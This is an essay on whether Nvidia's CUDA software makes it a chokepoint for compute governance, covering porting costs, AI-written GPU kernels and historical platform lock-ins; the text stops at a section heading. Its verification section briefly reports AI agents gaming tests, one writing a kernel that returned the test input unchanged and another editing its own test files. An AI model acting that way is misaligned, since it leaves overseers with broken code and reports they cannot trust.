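# CUDA lock-in and compute governance: whether Nvidia's software makes it a chokepoint

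## What CUDA is and what would make its owner a chokepoint

CUDA is the software platform for programming graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia, the American chip company. It consists of a programming language close to C++, a compiler, a runtime, a large collection of libraries and other tools. Nvidia owns CUDA, gives it away free and builds it for its own chips. Much of the world's AI work depends on it, which raises the question for governments of whether Nvidia could serve as a chokepoint, a place where an authority could see who runs large AI computations or stop some of them. Talk of "CUDA lock-in" tends to merge users' dependence on Nvidia's software with Nvidia's control over its chips, and answering the question requires separating the two.

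### Why AI runs on GPUs

A neural network is, for the computer, a long series of matrix multiplications with simpler operations in between. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B is a sum of products:

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik × B_kj

Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each produces a matrix with about 16.8 million entries. Each entry takes 4,096 multiplications and nearly as many additions, for a total of about 137 billion floating-point operations (FLOP). No entry depends on any other, so a machine with enough arithmetic units can compute thousands of them at once.

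A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, is poorly suited to this. It has dozens of cores, or at most a few hundred, each able to handle complicated tasks. A GPU has many thousands of simpler cores that run in parallel, according to a *Communications of the ACM* column on Nvidia's rise. Engineers first used this design to colour the pixels of a screen. The *Introduction* to Nvidia's programming guide states that a GPU also has much higher memory bandwidth than a CPU of similar price and power draw. Higher bandwidth matters because arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives too slowly.

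### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

Most AI researchers never write code for the GPU itself. They write Python, using a framework such as PyTorch, an open-source library that began at Meta. In PyTorch the whole multiplication is one line, `C = A @ B`.

PyTorch checks where the two matrices are stored. If they are in an Nvidia GPU's memory, it typically calls a routine in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for linear algebra. cuBLAS contains many kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) for the same job and selects one to fit the matrices' shape, the number format and the chip model. Much of CUDA's value lies in this step, because a textbook kernel would give the same answer at a small fraction of the speed.

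cuBLAS then launches the chosen kernel through the CUDA runtime, a library for routine chores such as reserving GPU memory and copying data. The runtime in turn calls the driver, the software on the host computer that passes work to the GPU. Nvidia's *The CUDA Driver API* documents the last call in the chain, `cuLaunchKernel`. It specifies the kernel, the number of parallel threads that should run it, and its inputs, in this case the memory addresses of A, B and C. The driver queues the command, the GPU fetches it, and the chip's scheduling circuits spread the work over groups of cores, each of which computes a patch of C. That final call carries no label to say whether the multiplication belongs to a chatbot or to a weather forecast.

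The driver is separate from the CUDA Toolkit, which holds the compiler, the runtime and the libraries. Nvidia's *The CUDA platform* compares the driver to "the operating system of the GPU". Every use of the GPU requires the driver, even without the Toolkit. This includes drawing a desktop and running programs written for Vulkan and Direct3D, which are graphics interfaces unrelated to CUDA.

### How CUDA code becomes machine code

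Programmers usually write kernels in CUDA C++, which is ordinary C++ with annotations that mark which functions run on the GPU. Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, sends the CPU code in each source file to a standard C++ compiler and the GPU code to what Nvidia calls "the proprietary NVIDIA compilers and assembler" in its manual.

The GPU's part is then translated twice. It first becomes PTX (Parallel Thread Execution), a human-readable instruction format for an idealised GPU, and then machine code for a specific generation of chips. A finished program usually contains several versions of its machine code and a copy of the PTX.

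CUDA programs are compiled through PTX because Nvidia changes the instructions its chips execute. CPU makers publish an instruction set and keep to it, so old programs run on new computers. Nvidia's manual explains that the company could not promise the same for GPUs without giving up regular improvements to them. For example, machine code for a chip that Nvidia classes as compute capability 9.0 will not run on one classed as 10.0. When a program runs on a chip newer than itself, the driver compiles the PTX for that chip and saves the result for next time. The compiler for this step is part of the driver, according to Nvidia's developer blog. Ian Buck, who led CUDA's creation at Nvidia, told Computer Weekly that code written for CUDA 1.0 can still run on the company's latest architecture, Vera Rubin.

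The upper layers of the CUDA stack are easier to replace than the lower ones, at least for users who keep Nvidia's chips. Triton, a Python-based language from OpenAI, lets programmers write fast kernels without Nvidia's proprietary libraries, and other firms' compilers can produce PTX. On an Nvidia chip, however, code from either route still passes through Nvidia's translation tools and driver.

### Twenty years of CUDA

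Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 as a free development kit for scientists who wanted to use GPUs for calculation without learning graphics programming. Buck credits its success to the team's decision to change the C language as little as possible. CUDA's place in AI dates from 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used it to train AlexNet on two Nvidia GPUs and won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of neural-network routines, in 2014, and a $129,000 AI server in 2016, several of which it gave to universities and to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. By late 2023, about 250 CUDA libraries were in wide use. *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Nvidia, marking the platform's twentieth anniversary in November 2026, counted more than 1,000 libraries and more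 than 11 million developers. Nvidia had given a figure of 6 million developers in *20 Years of CUDA* (2026), a post for its March conference. Neither developer count measures CUDA's share of AI work, and the near-doubling in eight months looks more like a change of definition than growth in users.

### Compute governance

Policy researchers became interested in Nvidia by asking which input to AI a government could control. Compute governance means using access to AI computing hardware, or knowledge about it, to govern how people build and use AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the case for it. The paper compares computing power ("compute") with the other inputs to AI, chiefly data, algorithms and skilled people, and identifies four properties that make compute governable.

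Compute is detectable because a large cluster needs a building, a grid connection, permits and a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide such a site underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. The owner has to keep records and share them for others to learn that.

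Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, most simply by unplugging the network cable. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. There is no comparable measure of a research team's talent.

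A few firms supply AI compute. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia is the dominant designer of data-centre GPUs, with a market share that Sastry and colleagues put at over 90% in early 2024.

They argue that these properties could help a government see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules. Their examples range from an international chip registry to hardware that an authority could disable remotely. They disagree among themselves about which of these, if any, would be wise. The dangers they list include intrusion on privacy, leaks of commercial secrets, and the concentration of power in whoever operates the controls. They also warn of decoupling, in which the targets of a control build or buy a supply that it doesn't cover.

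Later work strengthened the case for monitoring the chip supply in particular. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how one state could check another's compliance with a treaty and concluded that tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread a single training run over many sites, so a search for one enormous building is less likely to work. The chips still come from a narrow supply chain, where a monitor can record them at the start and then try to track them.

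CUDA doesn't fit this account neatly, because all four properties belong to hardware and CUDA is software that anyone can download. By itself, it resembles the algorithms that Sastry and colleagues describe as hard to withhold. But without a translation or emulation layer, it runs only on Nvidia's GPUs, which are the kind of hardware they describe as easy to withhold.

### Four conditions for a useful chokepoint

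Compute can be governable even if no single vendor is the right place to govern it. Nvidia can serve as a chokepoint only if four conditions hold, and these conditions structure the rest of the argument.

The first is coverage, the share of the relevant AI computing that a check at the vendor would reach. Which computing is relevant depends on the rule. For a limit on very large training runs, big clusters matter and gaming cards can be left out. Coverage also differs between new sales and chips already in use, because a feature added to next year's hardware doesn't change older chips.

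Whether a vendor is a chokepoint also depends on how much it can see of what users do. It might know who bought a chip, where the chip is now, how heavily it is used, or what it is computing. Each of these tells a regulator more than the last but is harder to find out. The vendor's share of computing matters too. If, for illustration, a vendor supplied 80% of the relevant computing but could observe activity on only a quarter of its machines, a regulator would see a fifth of the total.

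A vendor also needs a way to act on what it sees, such as refusing a sale, withholding an update or disabling a feature. To count as enforcement, the measure must work against a user who resists it. A check that the machine's owner can switch off works only on owners who cooperate.

Finally, exit has to be expensive, since a check gives users a reason to leave. Let b be the burden that the check puts on a user, s the switching cost (what the user must spend or lose to move to another platform, beyond the price of the new product), and d the advantage of Nvidia's product over the best rival, which is negative when the rival is better. The user stays as long as

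b < s + d

Lock-in in the strict sense occurs when d is negative but the user stays because of s. CUDA mainly affects s, for instance through the code a team would have to rewrite, while the speed and availability of the chips affect d. Someone who observes only that customers stay cannot tell whether d or s is the reason. The difference matters for how long a chokepoint would last, because a rival's better chip can eliminate d in a single product generation, whereas s falls as moving code gets easier.

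### Nvidia's three roles

Nvidia sells chips, publishes software and grants licenses, and each role gives it a different kind of power over its users.

As a seller, Nvidia chooses whom to supply and on what terms, within the limits of US export law. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. Fleet Intelligence is software, but Nvidia can insist on it because neoclouds want its chips, and it could do so whatever language their tenants wrote programs in.

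Nvidia writes and publishes the CUDA Toolkit, the driver and the firmware (low-level code that runs on the chip itself), so it can change what the next version of each does. Users can often decline to install a new version, but this is harder when the chip accepts only firmware with Nvidia's cryptographic signature.

As CUDA's licensor, Nvidia sets the legal terms for using the software. Nvidia has to enforce those terms in court, so they bind a company that has assets to lose in a country where Nvidia can sue. They do not technically prevent a machine from running the software.

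Because Nvidia holds all three roles, it is easy to confuse the powers it gets from CUDA with those it gets from elsewhere. Two imaginary cases help to separate them. In the first, Nvidia sells the same chips as today but publishes CUDA's source code and helps AMD, its main rival in GPUs, run every CUDA program at full speed. In the second, CUDA stays closed and every AI developer keeps using it, but a dozen manufacturers make the chips and write the drivers and firmware for them. We can work out which of the four conditions come from CUDA and which come from the chips by asking, in each case, what Nvidia could still reach, see and stop, and how easily its users could leave.

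## Why leaving CUDA is costly, and how far AI coding tools have cut the cost

A chokepoint at Nvidia would last only while its customers found it expensive to leave. The expense varies widely. A student whose model uses only standard PyTorch operations may need to change just a few lines to run it on another company's chip. A company that serves a chatbot to millions of people has code and tools built for Nvidia hardware, and staff used to working with it. Even Amazon, which designs its own AI chips, once described CUDA in internal documents as a major roadblock to their adoption, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*.

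### What a company has to replace

Rewriting custom kernels is the most visible part of the work of leaving CUDA. PyTorch's built-in operations cover most of a neural network, but AI companies write their own kernels for steps that are new or that take up much of the running time. DeepSeek's V4 model, for example, needs kernels that standard frameworks lack because it uses an unusual form of attention, the step in which a language model weighs the earlier words of a text. vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models, also rely on specialised CUDA kernels (Zang, Tao et al., *KernelGenBench*, 2026). In scientific computing, moving a large CUDA codebase by hand can take months, according to *Kaizen* (2026), a study of automated translation.

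A rival also has to match Nvidia's tuned libraries, and a few routines in them matter far more than the rest. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured where the time goes when Nvidia's A100 chips run AI models. With a 70-billion-parameter language model, already optimised routines for matrix multiplication and attention took 86% of the time, and four kernels from Nvidia's cuBLAS library alone took 83%. Suppose a rival's chip is 20% cheaper and has the same rated speed, but its versions of those routines run at half the speed of Nvidia's. The total time rises from 1 to 0.86 × 2 + 0.14 = 1.86, so the same work costs 0.8 × 1.86, or about 1.5 times as much as on Nvidia's chip, despite the lower price.

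Large models also need software that lets many chips work together. In training, each GPU computes corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and the GPUs must add these together before the next step. On Nvidia hardware, NCCL (the Nvidia Collective Communications Library) handles this exchange. AMD maintains a modified copy for ROCm, its largely open-source counterpart to CUDA. Nvidia said in 2025 that it would not help AMD adapt that copy to a coming redesign, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia has since been more open with NIXL, a newer library that moves data between the machines serving a model, and accepted AMD's first changes to it in June 2026.

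Programmers who leave CUDA may also lose tools that show why a kernel is slow or wrong. Zang and colleagues tested AI-written kernels on Nvidia's platform and five others. One of their safeguards against cheating used a profiler to confirm that a kernel had really run, but they could apply it only on Nvidia's hardware because the other platforms had no equivalent tool. On chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese maker, the compiler sometimes hung or crashed.

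The staffing cost is harder to estimate. Engineers who know CUDA have to learn another system, and few people already know one. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's whole plan for MoRI, its library for spreading a model over many machines, depends on five or six engineers.

The last difficulty is that something may fail after the move, perhaps without anyone noticing. One of AMD's kernels added numbers into memory that it had not cleared first. Under light load, the model kept producing fluent text, but its answers were wrong, and it scored zero on a test of school mathematics. AMD fixed the bug in June 2026. A milder fault was still unfixed in July. With exactly 64 simultaneous requests, it lowered the score from about 94% to about 80%. Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X chip because of unreliable memory and poor software, and skipped the next two chips before committing to the MI455X.

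### Why each user makes CUDA more useful

Every developer who writes for CUDA leaves behind code that others can reuse, finds bugs that others then avoid, and joins the pool of people an employer can hire. Economists call this a network effect. In its simplest form, a platform's value to a newcomer is q + an, where q is its own quality, n is the number of other users and a is what each of them adds. A rival with quality q′ and n′ users attracts the newcomer only if

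q′ − q > a(n − n′)

A better product can therefore lose to a more popular one. Developers might all gain by moving together, but whoever moves first gives up the larger network and gets little in return.

vLLM's developers accept a change only after it passes automated tests. Where a test exists only for Nvidia chips, a change can break vLLM on AMD chips and still be accepted, leaving AMD's users to find the fault. AMD aimed to reach at least 90% of Nvidia's test coverage by its July 2026 conference but missed the target.

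It is less clear whether the network effect extends to AI coding tools, which learn from public code. Chris Lattner, whose company Modular makes software that runs on many kinds of chip, argues that chip software is a niche field with few public examples to learn from. Many of those examples are presumably in CUDA. But when Agarwal and colleagues gave one open model the same problems in two languages, it solved none in CUDA C++ and 10.7% in Triton, a much younger language. Most of its CUDA attempts failed in the surrounding C++ code, before reaching the GPU logic.

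### When a buyer moves

A buyer gains by switching when the savings, discounted to today's money, exceed the cost of the port:

S/(1 + r) + S/(1 + r)² + … + S/(1 + r)^T > F

Here S is the yearly saving, r the discount rate, T the number of years over which the buyer counts the savings, and F the one-off cost of porting.

Suppose a rival's chips cost 20% less for the same work. A buyer that spends $1 billion a year on chips would save $200 million a year, and one that spends $5 million would save $1 million. Porting costs differ much less, because rewriting a kernel takes the same effort whether it will run on a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. The table assumes that F is $20 million for every buyer and that buyers count three years of savings, discounted at 10% a year, which makes them worth about 2.49 times one year's savings. All these numbers are illustrative.

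| Yearly spending on chips | Yearly saving | Three years' savings today | Result | Yearly burden that would drive the buyer out if prices were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | $2.5 million | stays | 161% of spending |
| $50 million | $10 million | $25 million | moves | 16% of spending |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $497 million | moves | 0.8% of spending |

The break-even point is a budget of about $40 million a year. The last column assumes the rival has no price advantage and shows how much a check at Nvidia could cost a buyer before the buyer left. That amount is about $8 million a year in every case, which is more than the smallest buyer's whole budget but a negligible share of the largest buyer's. Lock-in is therefore weakest for the largest buyers, which are the most important ones for compute governance to reach because they can afford the biggest training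 runs.

The market in 2026 fits this pattern. Anthropic has announced that it will deploy two gigawatts of AMD's chips. AMD has also promised stock to OpenAI and Meta. If they buy enough hardware and AMD's share price reaches $600, that stock could be worth about 105% of what they pay for the hardware. Such a discount would far exceed any plausible porting cost, but small buyers cannot get one.

Porting costs rise somewhat with a company's size, because a large company has more models to move and more to lose from a failure. But even if the port cost an extra tenth of a year's spending, the billion-dollar buyer would pay $120 million to save $497 million. The bigger complication is that small buyers often don't pay F themselves. If AMD, Google or an open-source project does the work once, everyone who uses the result can leave Nvidia for the cost of testing it. Buyers can also move only some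 jobs to other chips, and no check at Nvidia would cover those jobs.

### What the licence forbids

The cheapest port would be to keep the CUDA code and translate it automatically, but Nvidia's licence restricts this. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) for CUDA 13.3 forbids users to "reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any portion of the output" of its tools to translate that output for a non-Nvidia platform. A separate clause permits them to use the toolkit only to develop applications for systems with Nvidia GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that the translation ban has come with the software since CUDA 11.6, and that the apparent targets are a tool called ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers.

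How far the ban applies to a tool depends on what the tool translates. ZLUDA works on compiled programs, replacing Nvidia's libraries with its own files and translating the program's PTX for an AMD chip as the program runs. TechPowerUp (2024) describes ZLUDA as converting CUDA to ROCm, and an Intel tool as converting it to SYCL, an open standard. ZLUDA comes closest to what the licence describes because PTX is output of Nvidia's compiler.

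HIPIFY, a free tool from AMD, instead translates a developer's CUDA source code into HIP, AMD's close imitation of CUDA C++. For example, it changes `cudaMalloc`, the call that reserves GPU memory, to `hipMalloc`. SCALE, from the startup Spectral Compute, compiles CUDA source code directly for AMD's chips. A developer's own source code is not output of Nvidia's tools, so the wording about decompiling doesn't fit either product. A developer who also used Nvidia's toolkit to build the AMD version could still breach the clause on Nvidia systems. Neither clause forbids asking an AI model to write a new kernel from a description of what it should compute.

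The licence also lets Nvidia end it if a user fails to correct a breach within 30 days of notice, or if Nvidia decides to stop providing the software in a country. Users agree to obey US export law and to give Nvidia the information it reasonably requests to verify that they are complying with the licence. The licence sets no limit on the size of a training run.

Translated code gives the right answers but may run slowly, because programmers tune kernels to the details of a chip. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre chips up to the MI355X used groups of 64. AMD's MI455X switches to 32 and borrows so much else that Shan and colleagues call its instruction set a clone of that of Hopper, Nvidia's 2022 design, so CUDA habits should carry over better. But AMD must now write and test separate kernels for its old and new chips, so some of the work of supporting AMD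 has to be redone for the new generation.

### Moving at the level of PyTorch

Because most AI code sits above CUDA, a chip maker that supports PyTorch well can spare its customers much of the work of porting their code. Google and Amazon both took this route in October 2026. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) describes an open-source collaboration between Google and Meta that lets PyTorch run natively on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A developer can first run a model one operation at a time to find errors, then have PyTorch compile it for speed. Amazon opened a public test version of TorchNeuron, which does the same for its Trainium chips, according to *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026).

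智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) reports that Google has run TorchTPU's training software on up to 8,000 of its Ironwood chips. When training an 8-billion-parameter model, the software used up to 52% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity. One Indian AI company more than quadrupled its total inference output (inference is running a trained model) after adopting the software. However, Google says some models may need design changes or custom kernels to get the most from a TPU.

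ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026) points out that PyTorch code that runs easily on a TPU may not run as fast as on an Nvidia GPU, because PyTorch's developers have tuned it for CUDA. The report also describes the wider availability of rival chips, which may matter as much as the software. Google now sells TPU systems to other companies, Oracle plans to rent out TPUs from 2027, and Amazon is ready to sell Trainium to outside data centres. A customer tied to one cloud company therefore has more alternatives to Nvidia than before.

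Newer languages do something similar for custom kernels. A programmer who writes in Triton describes what should happen to a block of a matrix and lets the compiler assign the work to individual threads, so the compiler can target several makers' chips. TileLang works similarly but gives the programmer finer control over memory. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2026 that TileLang and coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct programs by themselves) had made AI software easier to develop. Such languages make kernels portable but don't by themselves make them fast. Agarwal and colleagues cite a TileLang kernel that passed a standard correctness test but ran 300 times slower than PyTorch.

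### Ten hours for d-Matrix and a weekend for AMD

The boldest claim that leaving CUDA now takes little work comes from Infinity, a San Francisco startup. Its founder, Jeremy Nixon, told Business Insider that Infinity's coding agents had rebuilt CUDA-like software for the chip company d-Matrix in about 10 hours.

The Next Web's *This startup raised $15M to break Nvidia’s tightest grip on AI* reports that Infinity's agent, Ignition, reached 92% of the new chip's peak performance 10 hours after starting work on it, and had three complete models running within 10 days. The customer gives a similar account in d-Matrix's *Advancing Full-Model AI Inference on Corsair with Infinity* (2026), with matrix multiplication running across the chip's 32 compute units within hours and complete models within days. Ignition therefore most likely produced one fast operation in the 10 hours, though the most important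 one, and a way to run a few models in the 10 days. Nixon says in SiliconANGLE (2026) that Ignition can also create compilers, debuggers and profilers. But CUDA has more than 1,000 libraries, and d-Matrix's chip is for inference only.

The result is still impressive. d-Matrix's Corsair chip has its own instruction set, and there was no established library of Corsair models for the agent to copy from. Lattner's point about scarce examples should have fully applied, yet the agent took days to do work that has usually taken specialist teams at chip companies years.

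AMD is a better test, because its GPUs compete directly with Nvidia's for the largest customers. SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap, but by July 2026 Shan and colleagues gave it a "great chance of success" if it sped up production of its new server rack and gave its own software teams enough GPUs. One of their reasons was that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, had used the company's AI model Claude to get its internal inference software working on AMD hardware over a weekend. But Anthropic already ran Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips, so its code was less tied to CUDA than most companies' code is. Shan and colleagues also report that their own team of two and a half engineers used AI agents to diagnose and repair faults in vLLM and SGLang. They judge that the team could not have done this three to six months earlier.

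Their assessment of ROCm is less favourable for models that span several machines. Operators of large services now split inference into two stages, processing the prompt and generating the answer, and run them on different machines. They also spread a single model over dozens of GPUs. The CUDA ecosystem has combined these techniques since early 2024, whereas AMD published its first recipe for doing so in January 2026. AMD has since made several such optimisations work together, but only for particular models and layouts, and one combination failed with a memory fault. No version of the software could yet spread a model over that many GPUs on the MI455X, the chip that the big customers are waiting for.

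### How good AI-written kernels are

Several teams tested AI-written kernels in 2026. The usual test is KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which a model must replace PyTorch code with a faster kernel. Agarwal and colleagues used its simplest problems. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the whole set, with stricter checks. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its problems from the live servers of the Chinese company Alibaba. Zang and colleagues ran the same 110 PyTorch operations on six platforms.

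| Study | Best or main system | Chips | Correct | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Nvidia A100 | 91% | faster than PyTorch on 22 of 56 problems, by a median of 1.24 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Nvidia H200 | 96–99% | 0.88 times PyTorch's |
| Zang and colleagues | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Nvidia and five other platforms | 83–96% | 0.80–0.89 times the built-in operation's on five platforms, 0.18 on the sixth |
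| Yang and colleagues | best of six coding agents | Nvidia H20 and an unnamed rival | – | 10.7% of the hardware's limit |

The best models of December 2026 are newer than any in the table, so these scores are a lower bound. For the strongest systems, the main difficulty had become making kernels fast rather than correct, especially on real workloads. Yang and colleagues compared each kernel's running time with the shortest time the chip would need to do the arithmetic and move the data, and gave more weight to the operations that used the most server time. None of the six agents matched the kernels that Alibaba already ran.

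Specialised systems do better. Yang and colleagues built an agent that measures its kernels, revises them and consults a library of 298 files of reference code and 244 documents on optimisation. In a case study, its kernels outperformed Alibaba's hand-tuned ones on two attention operations. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) lists a system called CUDA Agent as 86% correct on KernelBench and 3.09 times as fast as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, gave each model five separate attempts and no chance to learn from the results.

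Zang and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for someone leaving Nvidia, because they tested AI coding tools on the same tasks across different chips. Claude Code lost little accuracy away from Nvidia, but it used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge) and took up to twice as long. Weaker systems lost much more accuracy. With the model GLM-5.0, AutoKernel, an agent built for this kind of work, was 87% correct on Nvidia's platform but 25% correct on Iluvatar CoreX's. Still, the whole study used more than 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000 in fees to AI companies, which is trivial compared with the usual cost of a port.

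Agents also look more useful for porting CUDA code than for improving it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that AI-written kernels would cut a language model's running time on Nvidia's chips by only 1% to 2.5%, because Nvidia's libraries already handle the heavy operations well. A rival's engineers can tune those few operations by hand and leave the many smaller ones, where a mediocre kernel does little harm, to agents. Translating existing programs line by line is harder. *Kaizen* cites specially trained models that correctly translate 79% of CUDA programs into OpenMP, an open standard, and about 82% of individual kernels into SYCL.

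### Verification, training and Nvidia's answer

AI-written code needs careful checking, partly because models exploit weak tests. Asked for a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero, GPT-5.5 wrote one that detected the test's input and returned it unchanged. The test contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed and ran at 374 times PyTorch's speed. Agarwal and colleagues found that a block of zeros counted as a correct answer to 4 of 60 KernelBench problems. AMD's engineers had to stop their kernel-writing agent, GEAK, from editing the files that tested it.

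Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software startup to Nvidia and later founded another, calls verification "the biggest bottleneck". He expects it to become Nvidia's next advantage, since CUDA has the most extensive tools for it. Verification also takes hardware, because one engineer can direct dozens of agents and each agent needs GPUs to test its code. For AMD, at least, the shortage is shifting from programmers to GPUs for testing. AMD was adding 8,000 GPUs for its developers in 2026, but Shan and colleagues estimate that they would still have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia's developers have.

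Nearly all the evidence that companies can leave CUDA cheaply comes from inference. Infinity's work for d-Matrix and Anthropic's weekend port were both for inference, and Marshall Choy of the Korean chip startup Rebellions says that CUDA "is no longer a factor" in inference. A large training run uses thousands of chips together for weeks, so it depends heavily on communication software, and a small numerical fault can ruin a lot of work before anyone notices. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which shows that frontier training without CUDA is possible, but Google spent more than a decade building the chips and software for it. Companies subject to a rule on large training runs would therefore be more locked in to CUDA than those subject to a rule on inference, at least if they have not already built an alternative. But inference is on course to account for about two-thirds of spending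 on AI computing in 2026.

Nvidia also uses coding agents to speed up CUDA's development and to test it on a larger scale, says Ankit Patel, who runs its developer programmes, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026). He adds that developers use CUDA's libraries more and more, and argues that inference increases the need for closely matched hardware and software. These are good reasons to expect Nvidia's products to stay ahead, but they don't make a customer's code harder to move. If agents cut the $20 million port in the earlier example to $2 million, the break-even budget would fall from about $40 million a year to $4 million, and even the buyer that spends $5 million would leave for a rival that was 20% cheaper. Nvidia's use of agents would keep that buyer only if it prevented the rival from offering such a saving.

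## How earlier platform lock-ins lasted and how they ended

Cheaper porting makes it easier to leave CUDA, but it doesn't determine how soon Nvidia's customers will leave. Some earlier computing platforms outlived cheaper or faster rivals by decades, while others with loyal users disappeared within a few years. Economists disagree about why, and even about whether lock-in, strictly defined, is common.

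### The argument over QWERTY

The classic example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to around 1870, when the inventor Christopher Sholes kept rearranging the keys to stop the metal type bars from jamming. By the 1880s, rival firms were selling typewriters without type bars, which did not need his layout. Some had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. QWERTY was not yet entrenched, since the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of that decade. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of the rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

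David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had those machines. Retraining a typist was expensive, whereas a manufacturer could rearrange keys cheaply, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

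David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. Someone draws a ball at random from a mixture of red and blue, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Under this rule, red's share can settle anywhere from 0% to 100%. But if the chance of adding the more common colour is greater than its share, one colour eventually takes over. For example, suppose the chance of adding a red ball is r²/(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is red's current share. At a share of 60% the chance is 69%, and at 80% it is 94%. The winning colour depends on a few early draws, so nobody can predict it at the start. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In that model, chance events can commit an economy to an inefficient technology that ordinary taxes and subsidies don't easily dislodge.

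In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed the QWERTY example itself. They reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the record of competition among early keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak, its best-known rival. A user stays with a platform when b < s + d. In David's account, QWERTY has a negative d, but the switching cost s is large enough to outweigh it. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, d is close to zero and we can't infer the size of s from QWERTY's survival.

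Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. In 2009 experiments discussed in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stuck with an inferior product over time and found none. But the participants had no years-old code to rewrite, so such experiments show much more about whether users can coordinate a switch than about how much work switching takes.

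Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field, consider beginners, who have nothing to unlearn. If typing takes up a fifth of a typist's working time and QWERTY makes it 5% less efficient, choosing QWERTY costs a beginner about 1% of earnings. To justify that choice, the benefit of using the same layout as everyone else must be worth at least that much, which is surprisingly large given that most typists work mainly on their own keyboard. But this estimate depends on the assumed 5% penalty, which the two sides dispute.

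For the same reason, CUDA's own record is weak evidence of lock-in. Nvidia's chips have been the best available for most of CUDA's history, so customers would have had little reason to leave even if switching had been easy.

### Where successful challengers start

Farrell and Klemperer found that switching costs make it hard for a newcomer to take an incumbent's existing customers but can make it easier to win customers who have not yet chosen. An incumbent that charges everyone the same price would have to lower it for its captive customers too in order to compete for new ones, and it may prefer to keep its margins.

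This fits the history of computing in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999), by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein. Direct challenges to an established platform rarely worked. Successful new platforms usually began with users whom the incumbent served badly or not at all, such as the engineers who bought minicomputers and the hobbyists who bought the first personal computers. The platforms improved while serving these users, and only later competed for the incumbent's own customers.

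Incumbents often see a new market segment coming and still fail in it. In *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) studied IBM's response to the personal computer and Microsoft's to the internet. They reject the usual explanation that managers were complacent. IBM's PC business reached $4 billion and would have been the world's third-largest computer company by itself, and Microsoft's separate internet group grew to more than 4,000 people. The paper attributes the trouble to assets that the old and new businesses had to share, such as the company's reputation for reliability or for closed standards. Each business needed something different from these assets, and their managers fought over them. Both companies eventually folded the new unit back into the old organisation.

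A vendor can therefore keep its platform's users while the platform's share of all computing shrinks. The platform can also survive while its users buy their hardware from other companies. The histories of IBM's System/360, Microsoft Windows, Intel's x86 and 3dfx's Glide include both outcomes.

### IBM System/360

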